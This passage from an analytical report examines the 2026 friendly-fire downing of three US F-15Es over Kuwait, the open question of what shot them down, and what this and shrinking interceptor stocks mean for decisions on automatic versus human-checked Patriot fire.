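Less than a day later, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), gives a time equivalent to 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait and says that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the error.

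Central Command didn't say whether the weapon that shot down the three F-15Es was fired from the ground or the air. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, but TWZ couldn't confirm it. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a similar account from a second outlet, also based on unnamed sources. Until an investigation establishes what shot down the aircraft, the incident can't count as a Patriot accident or as evidence about the Patriot's automatic mode.

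The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October and attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire. So there is no confirmed case of a ground-based battery destroying an American aircraft in this war. But the list gives no individual causes for 45 lost Reaper drones and doesn't cover allied aircraft, so it doesn't rule out such a loss.

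If no such case emerges from more than 1,500 ballistic missile intercepts, that would show that large raids needn't lead to Patriot fratricide. But it wouldn't show why, because the Army hasn't said how its batteries divided decisions between people and software, and better identification or safer flight routes could also explain the lack of fratricide.

The F-15E losses support the Board's warning about mixed attacks. The mistake happened in the middle of a fight, when a rule that switched to automatic fire during raids would have protected friendly pilots least. The number of deaths when friendly aircraft are shot down also depends a lot on luck. All six people in the F-15Es survived, whereas all three shot down in 2003 died. A commander has to plan for either outcome.

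This war also made a wasted shot more serious. TWZ cites estimates by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, that the United States had about 2,300 Patriot interceptors before the war, 1,030 at the April ceasefire and roughly 800 by late July. Mint's *The US is burning through its supply of interceptors* quotes the Defense Department's inspector general, who found "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Pentagon's spokesman denied that stocks were depleted.

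In 2003, a battery that fired at a false track and hit nothing mostly wasted money. With a stock of about 800 interceptors, the same mistake also uses up interceptors that may be needed for real missiles. A battery that fired two interceptors at each of ten false tracks would use 2.5 percent of that stock. A few seconds of human checking could then save interceptors for real missiles as well as protect friendly aircraft, if the crew has that long during a raid.
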